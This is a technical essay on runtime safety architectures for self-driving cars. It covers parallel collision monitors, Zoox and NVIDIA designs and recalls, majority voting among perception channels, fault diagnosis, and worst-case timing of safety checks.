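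The model holds only if the lidar beams return to the sensor and there is a lidar point on the road in front of the obstacle. Smoke, dust, fog, rain and some very reflective or transparent surfaces can stop the beams from returning. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The main lidar in the Waymo dataset first hits the road 6.7 m away, so covering anything closer requires extra sensors mounted lower down.

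### From a missed obstacle to the brakes

Whenever the main system's list of objects or the lidar's list changes, the safety layer compares them. For each lidar obstacle that the main system has not detected, the safety layer calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop. If they could, it brakes the car. Otherwise the main system keeps control.

The safety layer can also limit the car's speed so that it can always stop within the distance at which detection is certain:

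$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD_{\text{stop}}} - aL$$

Here a is the car's deceleration, L the worst-case computing delay and D_stop the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin. For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues use a = 7.5 m/s², L = 0.01 s and obstacles at least 0.75 m tall, about the height of a saloon car's rear. The resulting speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which implies that D_stop is only about 21 m. The lidar has a range of 100 m, but its 32 beams are too far apart to guarantee detection of such a low obstacle at longer distances.

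The assumed delay looks too short. In the team's own measurements, lidar detection took up to 38 ms and the comparison and braking decision up to another 10 ms. But with a delay of 48 ms, the formula's limit falls only to about 17.4 m/s.

The team tested the detector on real data from 16 clear-weather scenes in the Waymo dataset, which contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. They removed 5,194 that were too close for the model, then all those that posed no risk of collision, which left 7,565. An automatic comparison found that the detector had correctly detected 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and the other ten to the detector splitting a vehicle into two boxes.

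This is good evidence that the detector rarely misses road users in clear weather, though it is weaker than it looks from the raw count, because the labels cover the same vehicles in consecutive frames and the researchers judged every doubtful case themselves.

The researchers tested the whole system in 2,400 simulator runs. The car's starting speed ranged from 5 to 40 m/s, with another vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead in its path. In one set of runs Apollo drove alone, and in another the car braked at full force from the start, which is the best any monitor could achieve. In the remaining runs, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's detections and left the safety layer to respond. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer avoided a collision in exactly the cases where immediate full braking did. Above that speed, it had more collisions than immediate braking.

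The result supports the speed limit, but only for one simple scenario. The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The pedestrian in the running example is moving, and the car's 20 m/s is above the limit, so the theorem doesn't apply. A standing adult is much taller than 0.75 m, and the lidar would probably detect them in time, but this isn't proven.

The detectability model also leaves out the later steps of the algorithm, which group points and filter noise. These steps reduce false alarms but could in principle discard a real obstacle that the verified step had found. Bansal and colleagues examined needless braking in much less depth than missed obstacles. When a vehicle was in the next lane, the safety layer caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed.

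### Zoox and NVIDIA

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a parallel monitor in cars that carry paying passengers. Zoox's safety case (2026) describes an extra layer of collision checking that tests the main system's planned trajectory using "its own perception and algorithms" and can intervene. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, calls it the Collision Avoidance System and describes it as "parallel and complementary" to the main AI. It works on raw sensor data and combines geometric algorithms with deep learning. The learned part may help it recognise more hazards, but it also means that engineers can't do what Bansal's team did for lidar and derive what the whole system will detect.

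A Zoox patent application, *Perception Collision Avoidance* (King, Kling and colleagues, 2020), gives more detail, though Zoox may not have deployed the design. The application describes a secondary system that may use only lidar and radar, with classical tracking methods such as Kalman filters. If the secondary system predicts a collision that the main system has missed, it brakes as hard as possible. If the main system fails, the secondary system brings the car to a gentle stop and keeps checking for obstacles on the way.

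Zoox chose this design but doesn't disclose how often its collision checker intervenes or how often it does so needlessly, so the published documents don't show how well the design works. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the safety case reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) adds that Zoox hasn't published its fleet's current predicted crash rate.

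NVIDIA has a similar design for a car with a human driver. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end AI stack for the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" for redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA doesn't explain in the announcement when the classical stack takes over or whether it has its own sensors. The system is level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must supervise it and can act as a further fallback. A Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so its monitor must handle problems without a driver as backup.

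### A person beside a stopped car

On 8 May 2025, a person on an e-scooter ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then started to move. It didn't touch the person, whose injuries from the collision were minor, but Zoox paused its driverless operations and recalled the software on 270 vehicles.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox filed, the defect could cause a car that was stationary, about to move off or travelling below 0.5 m/s to lose track of a person lying at certain places directly beside it and drive on. Zoox saw no such risk at higher speeds, partly because a "separate, parallel system" detects impacts and alerts the company's remote staff.

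That parallel system is an impact detector, and the report doesn't mention the Collision Avoidance System. Because the car never touched the person, the incident doesn't prove that the Collision Avoidance System failed. It may not have been due to intervene yet, or the person may have been outside the area it checks. The job advertisement describes its task as detecting near-collisions "along our intended driving path", and someone lying beside a wheel may not count as on that path. The impact detector may not have helped either. The incident began with an impact and the car still moved off, and alerting a remote employee doesn't by itself hold a car in place.

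Perception Simplex would have a similar gap without extra sensors, since its model excludes everything closer than the first lidar point on the road. Both systems focus on obstacles ahead of a moving car, where most crash energy comes from. A parallel monitor's coverage therefore depends on positions and speeds as well as types of object.

A more recent Zoox recall followed an incident in June 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away. The software could fail to detect and respond to such smoke, and Zoox updated all 105 affected cars. The report doesn't identify which system applied the brakes. A collision monitor is a poor safeguard here, because smoke can hide the obstacles it looks for. A separate check on operating conditions could stop the car before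 it enters the smoke.

### Losing the race

In a parallel design, a dangerous command can reach the actuators before the monitor interrupts. For a car at speed, this delay is often tolerable. If the monitor needs three cycles to detect the pedestrian, the example car uses 6 m of its 15 m margin and can still stop. Even when a late intervention can't prevent a crash, it reduces the impact speed.

Other actions cause harm immediately. A robot can't take back an object it has dropped, and a car moving off beside a person on the ground could injure them within a few centimetres. A gate makes more sense for the car's first movement, because the car is already stationary and waiting half a second for a check has almost no downside. Once moving, it can return to parallel monitoring.

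The planner's next command can also override an interrupt that arrives in time. Suppose the monitor orders full braking, but the planner's world model still shows an empty lane, so the planner orders constant speed 100 ms later. If the low-level controller follows the most recent command, it releases the brakes. The monitor's order therefore needs priority over the planner's and has to stay in force until the monitor withdraws it. Bansal and colleagues assume that all messages arrive on time and without loss, so their guarantee doesn't cover a lost brake command.

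### Two controllers, one car

Even when both controllers detect the pedestrian, they may respond differently. The planner might start to steer around the pedestrian just as the monitor brakes at full force. Hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for steering, so the combination can be worse than either manoeuvre alone.

King and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by having the secondary system slow the car along a trajectory without changing its path. This works if the path is sound. Bansal and colleagues give priority to the main system once it has detected the obstacle. In their example, a deer jumps in front of the car and the safety layer brakes because the main system has missed it. When the main system detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. Hitting the deer might be better than swerving into another vehicle, and a safety layer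 that can only brake cannot compare those outcomes. But the rule leaves the car unprotected if the planner has the right world model and still makes a bad plan.

Another conflict can arise when control returns to the planner. If the planner has kept planning for a car travelling at 20 m/s while the fallback slowed it to 8 m/s, the planner's next trajectory won't fit the car's actual speed. In a later Zoox patent application (Laurense, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), the main system avoids this by planning its new trajectory from the car's state on the stopping trajectory. The car follows the new trajectory only if whatever triggered the stop is gone.

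### Switching back and forth

If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger ends, the planner may immediately recreate the danger. The monitor brakes until the gap is just large enough, the planner accelerates until it is too small, and the monitor brakes again. Passengers would feel repeated jolts, and the driver behind could not predict what the car would do.

Phan and colleagues propose two remedies. The switch can simulate the advanced controller for a number of future steps and return control to it only if no new alarm would occur in that time, or it can wait until the machine is a set distance inside the safe region. In the car, the second remedy could mean braking when the gap falls to 26 m but returning control only once the gap exceeds the stopping distance by 10 m. In their experiments, the exact margin or number of steps made little difference.

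Both remedies depend on a reliable estimate of the state. If the monitor detects a pedestrian in one frame, loses them in the next and finds them again in the third, the danger appears to come and go although nothing on the road has changed. A simulation that starts from the frame without the pedestrian will predict a safe drive. A minimum braking time would keep the car braking through such gaps, but it would also prolong the braking after every false alarm.

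### A silent monitor

The system treats a parallel monitor's silence as permission to continue. If the monitor crashes, the car drives exactly as it did before but without protection, and the failure may go unnoticed until the monitor should have intervened. A blocking gate's crash is obvious because it stops the flow of trajectories.

The usual answer is a heartbeat, a signal that a component sends at fixed intervals while it is running. The receiver starts a timer after each signal and triggers a fallback if the next one is late. In King and colleagues' design, the secondary system brings the car gently to a stop if it receives no signal from the main system for longer than a set time. Mehmood and colleagues likewise put a time limit on each controller, and they suggest separate hardware so that a crashing controller can't also crash the decision module.

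Both of these arrangements watch the component that drives. A parallel design also needs a heartbeat from the monitor to something that can act if the heartbeat stops, such as the low-level vehicle controller. A gentle stop is the sensible response in that case too, because the planner may be working correctly and have lost only the monitor's protection.

A heartbeat can still arrive on time when the monitor cannot detect obstacles. If a separate process sends the heartbeat, it may continue after the checking program has frozen, and a monitor with mud on its lidar can also keep sending it. The monitor should therefore send a heartbeat only after it has completed a check on fresh data, and include the time of the sensor frame it used. A lidar monitor can also test its sensor by looking for returns from the road surface. Even an empty road reflects some of the beams, so if these returns disappear,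 the monitor should withhold its heartbeat even if it has detected no obstacle.

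## Ensemble voting, where several channels must agree

With a gate or a parallel monitor, the designer decides in advance which channel prevails in a disagreement. If the monitor flags a problem, the car brakes, even when the monitor is wrong. With a third channel, the car can follow the majority in each case. Suppose separate camera, radar and lidar channels each check whether a pedestrian is in the lane. If the camera channel misses the pedestrian, radar and lidar outvote it, and if the lidar channel reports a pedestrian who isn't there, camera and radar outvote it.

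The designer therefore doesn't have to trust any single channel or predict which one will fail. The machine can also keep running on its two good channels instead of stopping, which matters for an aircraft in flight or a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Steiner says in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* that safe self-driving cars must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure.

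In the classic form, triple modular redundancy, three units do the same job and a voter passes on the value that at least two of them support. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, added this to an open-source model of an airliner's autopilot. They tripled each sensor and simulated two faults, extra noise and a reading that drifts towards zero. With single sensors, a drift of 0.1% per second made the autopilot miss two of its four requirements, because it no longer settled on the commanded vertical speed in time or held it accurately. With three sensors of each type and one of them faulty, it met all four. The demonstration is clean, but the case is easy because the voter handled single numbers and the reported results cover at most one faulty sensor in each group.

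*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) explains that copies of one perception network give identical outputs for the same input, so comparing them reveals only random hardware errors such as flipped bits. To outvote a functional insufficiency, the channels have to differ in their sensors, training data or design.

### Any, two or all of three

Suppose each channel misses the pedestrian with probability e, and the channels fail independently. Under a two-of-three rule, the car misses the pedestrian if exactly two channels do or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, each with probability e²(1 − e), and all three channels fail together with probability e³:

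$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

If three channels each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, a vote that requires reports from at least two channels misses about one in 3,400. The other common rules require a report from any one channel or from all three.

| Rule | The car reacts if | Chance of missing the pedestrian | With e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of-three | At least one channel reports them | e³ | 0.0001% |
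| Two-of-three | At least two channels report them | 3e² − 2e³ | 0.03% |
| All-of-three | All three channels report them | 1 − (1 − e)³ | 2.97% |

The order reverses for ghost objects. Hanselaar and colleagues warn that each additional world model that can trigger the fallback makes an unnecessary fallback more likely.

The phrase "all channels must agree" is ambiguous. If all three channels must agree that the lane is free before the car drives on, a single report of a pedestrian stops the car. This rule is any-of-three in the table. If all three must instead agree that there is a pedestrian before the car brakes, the car won't brake when even one channel misses the pedestrian.

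Two-of-three voting is more reliable than a single channel only while each channel's error probability, e, is below one half. Perception networks usually have far lower error rates, but not always in the conditions where the car most needs help. In fog so thick that each channel misses 70% of pedestrians, a two-of-three vote misses 78%. The same arithmetic applies to hardware that wears out. In the model from *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022), a two-of-three system without repairs therefore eventually becomes less reliable than a single unit.

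### Three estimates of one pedestrian

*Theoretical Aspects of a Design Method for Programmable NMR Voters* (2015) distinguishes exact voting, which treats only identical values as equal, from inexact voting, which allows a tolerance. A voter can compare bits exactly, but voting on perception has to be inexact because two correct sensors almost never report exactly the same position. The voter also has to correct for timing differences between reports and work out which ones belong to the same object.

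The example car is again driving at 20 m/s towards a pedestrian about 40 m ahead. The three channels finish their measurements at different times, so the voter must subtract from each measurement the distance the car has covered since it was taken.

| Channel | Reported distance | Age of measurement | Distance now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 40.1 m | 0 ms | 40.1 m |
| Radar | 40.9 m | 50 ms | 39.9 m |
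| Camera | 42.6 m | 100 ms | 40.6 m |

With a tolerance of 1 m and no time correction, lidar and radar agree, and the voter rejects the camera's estimate even though it is sound. After the correction, all three estimates agree to within 0.7 m and average 40.2 m.

The tolerance matters just as much. Bozzano's voter averages all three values if they all agree or if no two agree. If exactly one pair agrees, it averages that pair. With the corrected distances and a tolerance of 0.4 m, only lidar and radar agree, so the voter excludes the camera value and outputs 40.0 m. With a tolerance of 0.6 m, lidar agrees with both radar and camera, but radar and camera disagree with each other. The published rule doesn't define an output for this case.

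Averaging the channels when none of them agree is a reasonable way to keep an autopilot running, but it is risky for locating a pedestrian. If the channels reported 40, 48 and 70 m, the voter would place the pedestrian at 52.7 m, where no channel detected anyone. A median voter, one of the options in *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), would output 48 m. One wrong channel cannot push the median outside the range of the two correct ones.

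The voter has to match objects across channels before it compares their distances. A common test for camera images is intersection over union, the area two bounding boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Voters often require a value of at least 0.5. At that threshold, two boxes of equal size no longer match if one is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, which is only about 17 cm for a pedestrian half a metre wide.

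An experiment in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) suggests how much accuracy voting can lose when cameras view the scene from different positions. Nagao and Machida ran one detector on images from five cameras mounted 0.3 m apart across a simulated car, and scored every result against the centre camera's view. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The centre camera scored 0.522, the cameras next to it about 0.39, and the outermost two 0.21 and 0.24. A two-of-three vote among the middle three cameras scored 0.402, well below the centre camera alone.

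The offset between cameras probably causes some of that loss. If two parallel cameras sit side by side 0.3 m apart and the system doesn't correct for the offset, a half-metre-wide pedestrian shifts by more than half their width between the two images, at any distance. Two correct detections of the same person then fail to match.

The *Connected Dependability Cage*, by Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), avoids this by putting every channel's objects into one coordinate frame, centred on the car's rear axle. It compares only objects inside a zone around the car that depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The voter checks each of these objects' class, distance and size, with tolerances that engineers derive from a hazard analysis.

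### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme

Tolerances don't help when the answers differ in kind. If one channel reports that the lane bends left, another that it bends right and a third that it runs straight, there is no majority, and an average could describe a lane that doesn't exist. For such outputs, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a primary system that predicts the lane, a guardian that judges whether that prediction is valid, and a fallback system that makes its own prediction. The car follows the primary prediction if the guardian accepts it and the fallback prediction otherwise.

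Let the primary be wrong with probability p, the guardian with probability g and the fallback with probability f, all independently. The car ends up with a wrong lane in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability pg.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong too, with probability p(1 − g)f.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, with probability (1 − p)gf.

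Adding these gives

$$pg + pf + gf - 2pgf$$

If all three rates equal e, this becomes 3e² − 2e³, the same as for a two-of-three vote. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give only the order of the error, e².

For a yes-or-no decision, the primary-guardian-fallback scheme gives the same result as majority voting. Mobileye (2024) gives the example of braking, with the camera as primary, radar as guardian and lidar as fallback. If camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows lidar, which must match one of them and so forms a majority.

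The formula also shows that the scheme can increase the error rate. Suppose the primary is wrong 1% of the time, and the guardian and fallback 10% each. The combined error is 1.18%, worse than the primary alone, mainly because the guardian rejects good predictions in favour of a poor fallback. Real guardians also have separate rates for false alarms, which do harm when the fallback is wrong, and missed errors, which let the primary's wrong predictions through. The scheme also moves the tolerance problem into the guardian, which still needs a threshold for how far a predicted lane may deviate before it becomes invalid.

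BMW uses a related design in its Personal Pilot L3, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). A comfort channel plans the driving with combined data from all sensors. Separately, the system computes safety constraints from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback trajectory if the car violates two or more of these constraints. The design combines voting with parallel interruption, because the comfort channel drives until the sensors vote to interrupt it.

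### Differently built models voting together

Software engineers have long tried to avoid shared bugs by having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. N-version machine learning applies the idea to models built in different ways. The gains so far are much smaller than the formula for independent errors predicts.

Nagao and Machida also tested all 35 possible groups of three from seven object detectors on 2,000 images from the centre camera. They give individual scores for five of the detectors, of which RetinaNet scored highest.

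| System | Best mAP |
|---|---|
| Single detector (RetinaNet) | 0.588 |
| Any-of-three | 0.593 |
| Two-of-three | 0.571 |
| All-of-three | 0.533 |

In 34 of the 35 groups, the two-of-three vote scored below the group's best single detector. The paper doesn't give the individual scores needed to judge the last group. In those 34 groups, using only the best detector would have given a higher mAP with a third of the computing.

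The detectors found different objects, but the voting rule discarded much of what they found. In the most diverse group, at least one detector was right on about 95% of the real and ghost objects in an average image, while all three were right on 64%. A two-of-three rule discards every pedestrian that only one detector finds. Requiring two of four detectors to agree gave the highest score in the study, 0.609, while requiring three of five gave 0.559, which suggests that a more lenient rule suited these models better.

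These results come from one simulated town and mostly small or older detectors. mAP also doesn't measure safety, because it doesn't distinguish a missed pedestrian in the car's path from a missed parked car across the street. A two-of-three vote could lower mAP and still prevent dangerous ghost braking.

Traffic signs are a simpler test, since each image has one correct label and the voter doesn't have to match bounding boxes. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three image classifiers and tested them on 6,315 pictures of German signs. They counted errors that could lead to a serious accident, such as reading a 30 km/h limit as 80, as severe.

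| System | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote was again slightly worse than the best single classifier. If the three classifiers had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on about 0.3% of the signs. It was wrong on 2.1%, so the classifiers often failed on the same signs.

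Weighted soft voting did better. Each classifier gives a probability for every possible sign, and the voter adds these up, giving more weight to models that made fewer dangerous errors on a separate set of pictures. A low-confidence prediction therefore counts for less than a high-confidence one. The gain over EfficientNetB0 was small, at about 17 fewer errors in 6,315 pictures, including six fewer severe ones.

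Weighting can also let one model decide every vote. EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, more than half the total, so its label always won when Gao and colleagues applied the weights to plain labels instead of probabilities. That system's accuracy should have equalled EfficientNetB0's 98.13%. The paper reports 97.13%, which is probably a misprint.

### Finding the faulty module

Voting identifies a channel that disagrees with others estimating the same thing. Perception software also contains modules that estimate different things, such as where the obstacles are and how far the car has moved since the last frame. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses disagreements across the whole system to identify which module has failed.

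A diagnostic graph has one node for each way a module or its output can fail, and it connects each test to the failures it might reveal. Some tests compare two outputs, such as the obstacles from lidar and from the camera. Others check a single output, for instance by testing whether the car's estimated movement between two frames is physically possible. In the simplest version, an algorithm looks for the smallest set of failures that explains all the test results.

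Suppose lidar and radar agree about a pedestrian, but the camera disagrees with both. A single fault in the camera channel would explain this. It would take two faults for lidar and radar to both be wrong in the same way, so the algorithm identifies the camera as faulty. In this case, the result is the same as a two-of-three vote.

If a test of the lidar alone also fails because too few beams are returning from the road, a faulty camera no longer explains all the results. This assumes that the tests raise no false alarms and that a comparison always fails when only one of its two outputs is wrong. Faults in both camera and lidar don't fit either, because the lidar–radar comparison would then have failed. The smallest remaining explanation is that lidar and radar are both wrong and the camera is right, but a vote would still have overruled the camera.

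Real tests do raise false alarms, so Antonante and colleagues also offer a probabilistic version. For each failure i, let fᵢ be 1 if the failure is present and 0 if not, dᵢ the chance that the test detects it, and aᵢ the chance of a false alarm. The test then passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1-d_i)^{f_i}(1-a_i)^{1-f_i}$$

If each of two outputs has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the test passes 96% of the time when both are right, 10% when one is wrong and 1% when both are wrong. The 1% figure is far too low when camera and lidar both miss the same pedestrian, because their lists then match and the test passes. Antonante and his co-authors recognise that such a test can pass when both detectors fail in the same way, and their framework allows other probability models. They also train a graph neural network to learn from data how test results relate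 to failures.

The team tested the monitors on the Apollo driving software in a simulator, recreating several realistic perception failures. Some of their algorithms identified faults more accurately than common baselines, and they typically ran in less than 5 ms. In realistic scenarios, they detected failures early enough for the car to stop before an accident. Comparing results over several moments in time improved fault identification slightly.

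The method requires engineers to list possible failures in advance, although they can add a generic "unknown" entry. The designer must also decide how the car responds to a failure. Knowing which module failed helps with that decision, because a car that has lost only its camera channel might continue slowly on lidar and radar, while one that has lost lidar and radar should probably stop.

### How a vote goes wrong

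When Gao's three classifiers gave three different labels, leaving no majority, the system used AlexNet's answer, although AlexNet was the least accurate. EfficientNetB0 would have been the obvious choice, and defaulting to AlexNet may have caused some of the majority vote's errors.

Two channels that disagree can't produce a majority. Aslam and colleagues tested their monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, with one camera model and one lidar model. They put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model detected a few points but no vehicle. When the box came within the monitored zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because there was an object in the road. The test demonstrates that the monitor detects disagreement, but not that it can resolve one, and the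 team reports no rates of false alarms or missed errors.

A wrong majority is more dangerous, because the system raises no alarm. If two of the three channels miss the pedestrian, they outvote the third. The *Connected Dependability Cage* would then exclude the correct channel from the combined world model as inconsistent. An inline gate using that channel would have stopped the car. BMW's rule has a similar gap in theory, since a violation that only one sensor channel detects does not trigger the fallback, although the comfort channel might still react to it. A designer can reduce the risk by using different rules for different decisions. For instance, the car could slow down when any channel reports an obstacle within braking distance, but make an emergency stop only when two do.

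Correct channels can also disagree. A lidar may detect a car beyond the camera's range, in which case the camera channel's empty list isn't evidence that the car is absent. The voter should count a channel as abstaining when that channel couldn't have detected the object. Disagreement is a worse problem when the channels vote on plans. If one channel plans to pass a stopped van on the left and another on the right, both plans may be safe, but their average would run into the van. A voter should therefore select one complete plan and never blend several.

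Outvoting a faulty channel also hides the fault. The car drives normally, so nobody may notice it has only two working channels. If another fails and the voter drops the wrong one of the two, a single faulty channel controls the car unchecked. The voter should therefore report every channel it overrules. The voters in *Voting Framework for Distributed Real-Time Ethernet based Dependable and Safe Systems* (2020) do this by outputting diagnostic information along with the result. The car also needs a rule for operating with fewer channels. In one design that Julitz and colleagues describe, two computers back each other up, and if one fails, the system can guarantee only a safe stop until both are working again.

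A channel that sends nothing can be as disruptive as one that sends a wrong value. The voter in *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* starts once it has a complete set of values, so a car using that approach would need a deadline after which the vote goes ahead without the missing channel.

Finally, the voter itself can fail, which makes its output unreliable even if all three channels are healthy. Bozzano and colleagues injected faults only into the sensors, so their results don't cover this. Tripling the voter doesn't solve the problem if a single component still has to combine the results. Julitz and colleagues describe a chip on which three processor cores each compare the three channels' outputs, but a fourth core repeats the vote and passes on the result, so the car still depends on that fourth core. A car with separate brake circuits could give each circuit its own voter, so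 that it would lose only part of its braking if one voter failed. Such a voter can be a few logic gates for a yes-or-no signal, but a voter for perception must also match objects, align times and apply tolerances, and a bug in any of those steps would affect every copy of the voter.

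## Does the check finish in time?

In the running example, the car must start braking within 15 m, which gives it 0.75 s at 20 m/s. Detecting the missed pedestrian, choosing a response and building up brake pressure must all happen in that time. The three patterns add delay at different points.

### Adding up the delays

With a gate on the world model, the time from the pedestrian stepping out to the car braking is

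$$T_{\text{gate}} = t_{\text{frame}} + t_{\text{perc}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{resp}} + t_{\text{brake}}$$

Here t_frame is the wait for the next sensor frame, t_perc the run time of perception and t_check that of the gate. t_resp is the time it takes to plan a response or switch to the fallback, and t_brake is the lag in the brakes. A parallel monitor with its own sensors doesn't have to wait for perception:

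$$T_{\text{parallel}} = t_{\text{frame}} + t_{\text{mon}} + t_{\text{persist}} + t_{\text{resp}} + t_{\text{brake}}$$

The monitor needs t_mon to get from sensor data to a verdict, and t_persist is any extra time an alarm must last before the car acts on it. For a vote that needs k channels to report the pedestrian, t_k is the time until the k-th of them does so:

$$T_{\text{vote}} = t_{\text{frame}} + t_k + t_{\text{vote}} + t_{\text{resp}} + t_{\text{brake}}$$

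Suppose three channels take 30, 60 and 140 ms, and two must report a pedestrian before the car can act. If all three detect the pedestrian, the car can act after 60 ms. If the 60 ms channel misses the pedestrian, the car has to wait 140 ms for the slowest channel.

At 20 m/s, a car travels 1 m during a 50 ms blocking check and 3 m while waiting for an alarm that comes 150 ms late. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 25 m. With the pedestrian 40 m away, the car can stop in time with either delay. If the pedestrian steps out at 27 m and we ignore the other delays, the gated car stops with 1 m to spare, while the car with the late alarm hits them at 4 m/s (14 km/h).

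That comparison is unfair to parallel interruption, because the car keeps following its previous command while a gate holds back the output. If a parallel monitor ran the same 50 ms check on the same frame, its alarm would arrive at the same time as the gate's rejection. Parallel alarms tend to come later because the design allows slower checks. A gate's added disadvantage is that the planner learns 50 ms later about the pedestrians that perception does detect.

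Delay can also do more harm than you would expect from the extra metres travelled. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) added delays to a camera-based driving network in a city simulator. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the car completed at least 11 of 12 routes. With 200 ms, it completed at most one and collided on at least ten. Results began to worsen at about 150 ms, so a 50 ms gate might be harmless in a fast system but disastrous in one that is already slow. However, Weng and Yun also had the car issue commands less often in the runs with long delays, which may explain part of the decline.

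*PRISA* (2026) describes a roadside system that uses lidar to assess collision risks at an intersection. It reports measured times of 21 ms for perception, 143 ms for predicting trajectories and 30 ms for assessing the risk, or 194 ms in all. A car at 20 m/s covers 3.9 m in that time. One of the system's two risk measures, time to collision, needs only current positions and speeds. A monitor that used only this measure could presumably skip the prediction and finish in about 51 ms.

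### Average and worst-case run time

To guarantee that a check finishes in time, engineers need its worst-case execution time, a bound that no run exceeds. The average can be far lower. *DriveMind* (2025), for example, reports an average of 38.81 ms per control step for its driving system. An ordinary step takes about 9 ms, but roughly once in 100 steps the system calls a large model for images and text, and that call takes 2,975 ms. If a gate had to wait for that call, a car moving at 20 m/s would travel 59.5 m.

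Sharing a computer with other programs makes a neural network's run time much harder to bound, even though a network of fixed size does nearly the same arithmetic on every image. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, ran a small image classifier 50,000 times on an RTX A6000 graphics processor (GPU) while other programs kept the computer's disk and memory busy. The median run took 0.83 ms, but the slowest took 98 ms longer than the fastest. The team had reserved a processor core for the classifier, but every run still had to go through the operating system and the GPU driver, which give no timing guarantees. When the team kept the whole loop on the GPU, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs fell to at most 0.086 ms across five networks. The researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and were presenting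 their own method.

Networks that share a GPU also slow each other down. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a camera detector took 30% longer at the 95th percentile when a lidar detector ran beside it, even though the camera detector had higher priority. A GPU generally doesn't interrupt a block of work once it has started, so an urgent task can have to wait for a less urgent one. When the team ran tasks from a self-driving bus on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer for vehicles and robots, the tasks missed 29.9% of their deadlines on average under the default scheduler and 7.8% under the team's scheduler.

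One remedy is to run a single network at a time. *DARIS* (2025) notes that this makes the worst case predictable but lowers GPU throughput. Another is to divide the GPU into partitions. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested this with voting networks in mind. Hardware partitions on a data-centre GPU almost eliminated late results for a medium-sized network, though some remained for larger ones. On the small Jetson Orin Nano, two networks slowed each other down even though each had its own half of the GPU's processing units, because together they drew so much power that the chip roughly halved its clock speed. On a larger Jetson with power to spare, the problem nearly disappeared. Three voting channels on one small chip could therefore run late together.

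When a gate misses its deadline, its timeout rule must either let the output through or block it. If a parallel monitor is late, the planner drives unchecked until the next result arrives. A voter can proceed without a late channel, but if its rule requires two reports, both remaining channels must then detect the pedestrian. A system can also keep a simpler monitor in reserve. *TriDrive* (2026), an experimental system that warns inattentive drivers, switches back to the car's existing driver monitor when its input data gets too old.

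### The latest safe moment to intervene

A deadline should come from the physical situation. The latest safe moment is the last time at which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. For a car braking in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, the time left until that moment is

$$t_{\text{left}} = \frac{d - v^2/(2a)}{v}$$

This gives a t_left of 0.75 s for a pedestrian 40 m away and 0.15 s for one 28 m away. The total delay must be shorter than t_left, because after that braking can no longer prevent a collision. If the car also has no room to steer around the pedestrian, it is in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state.

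The formula is too simple for bends and narrow gaps. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues used a more general method on a 1/10-scale racing car in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. Every 50 ms, their monitor takes the car's state and the learned controller's current command, and computes every position the car could reach in the next second if the command stayed the same. It represents these positions as a chain of boxes, deliberately oversized so that they are certain to contain the car's true path under the model. If no box touches a wall or an obstacle, the learned controller keeps driving.

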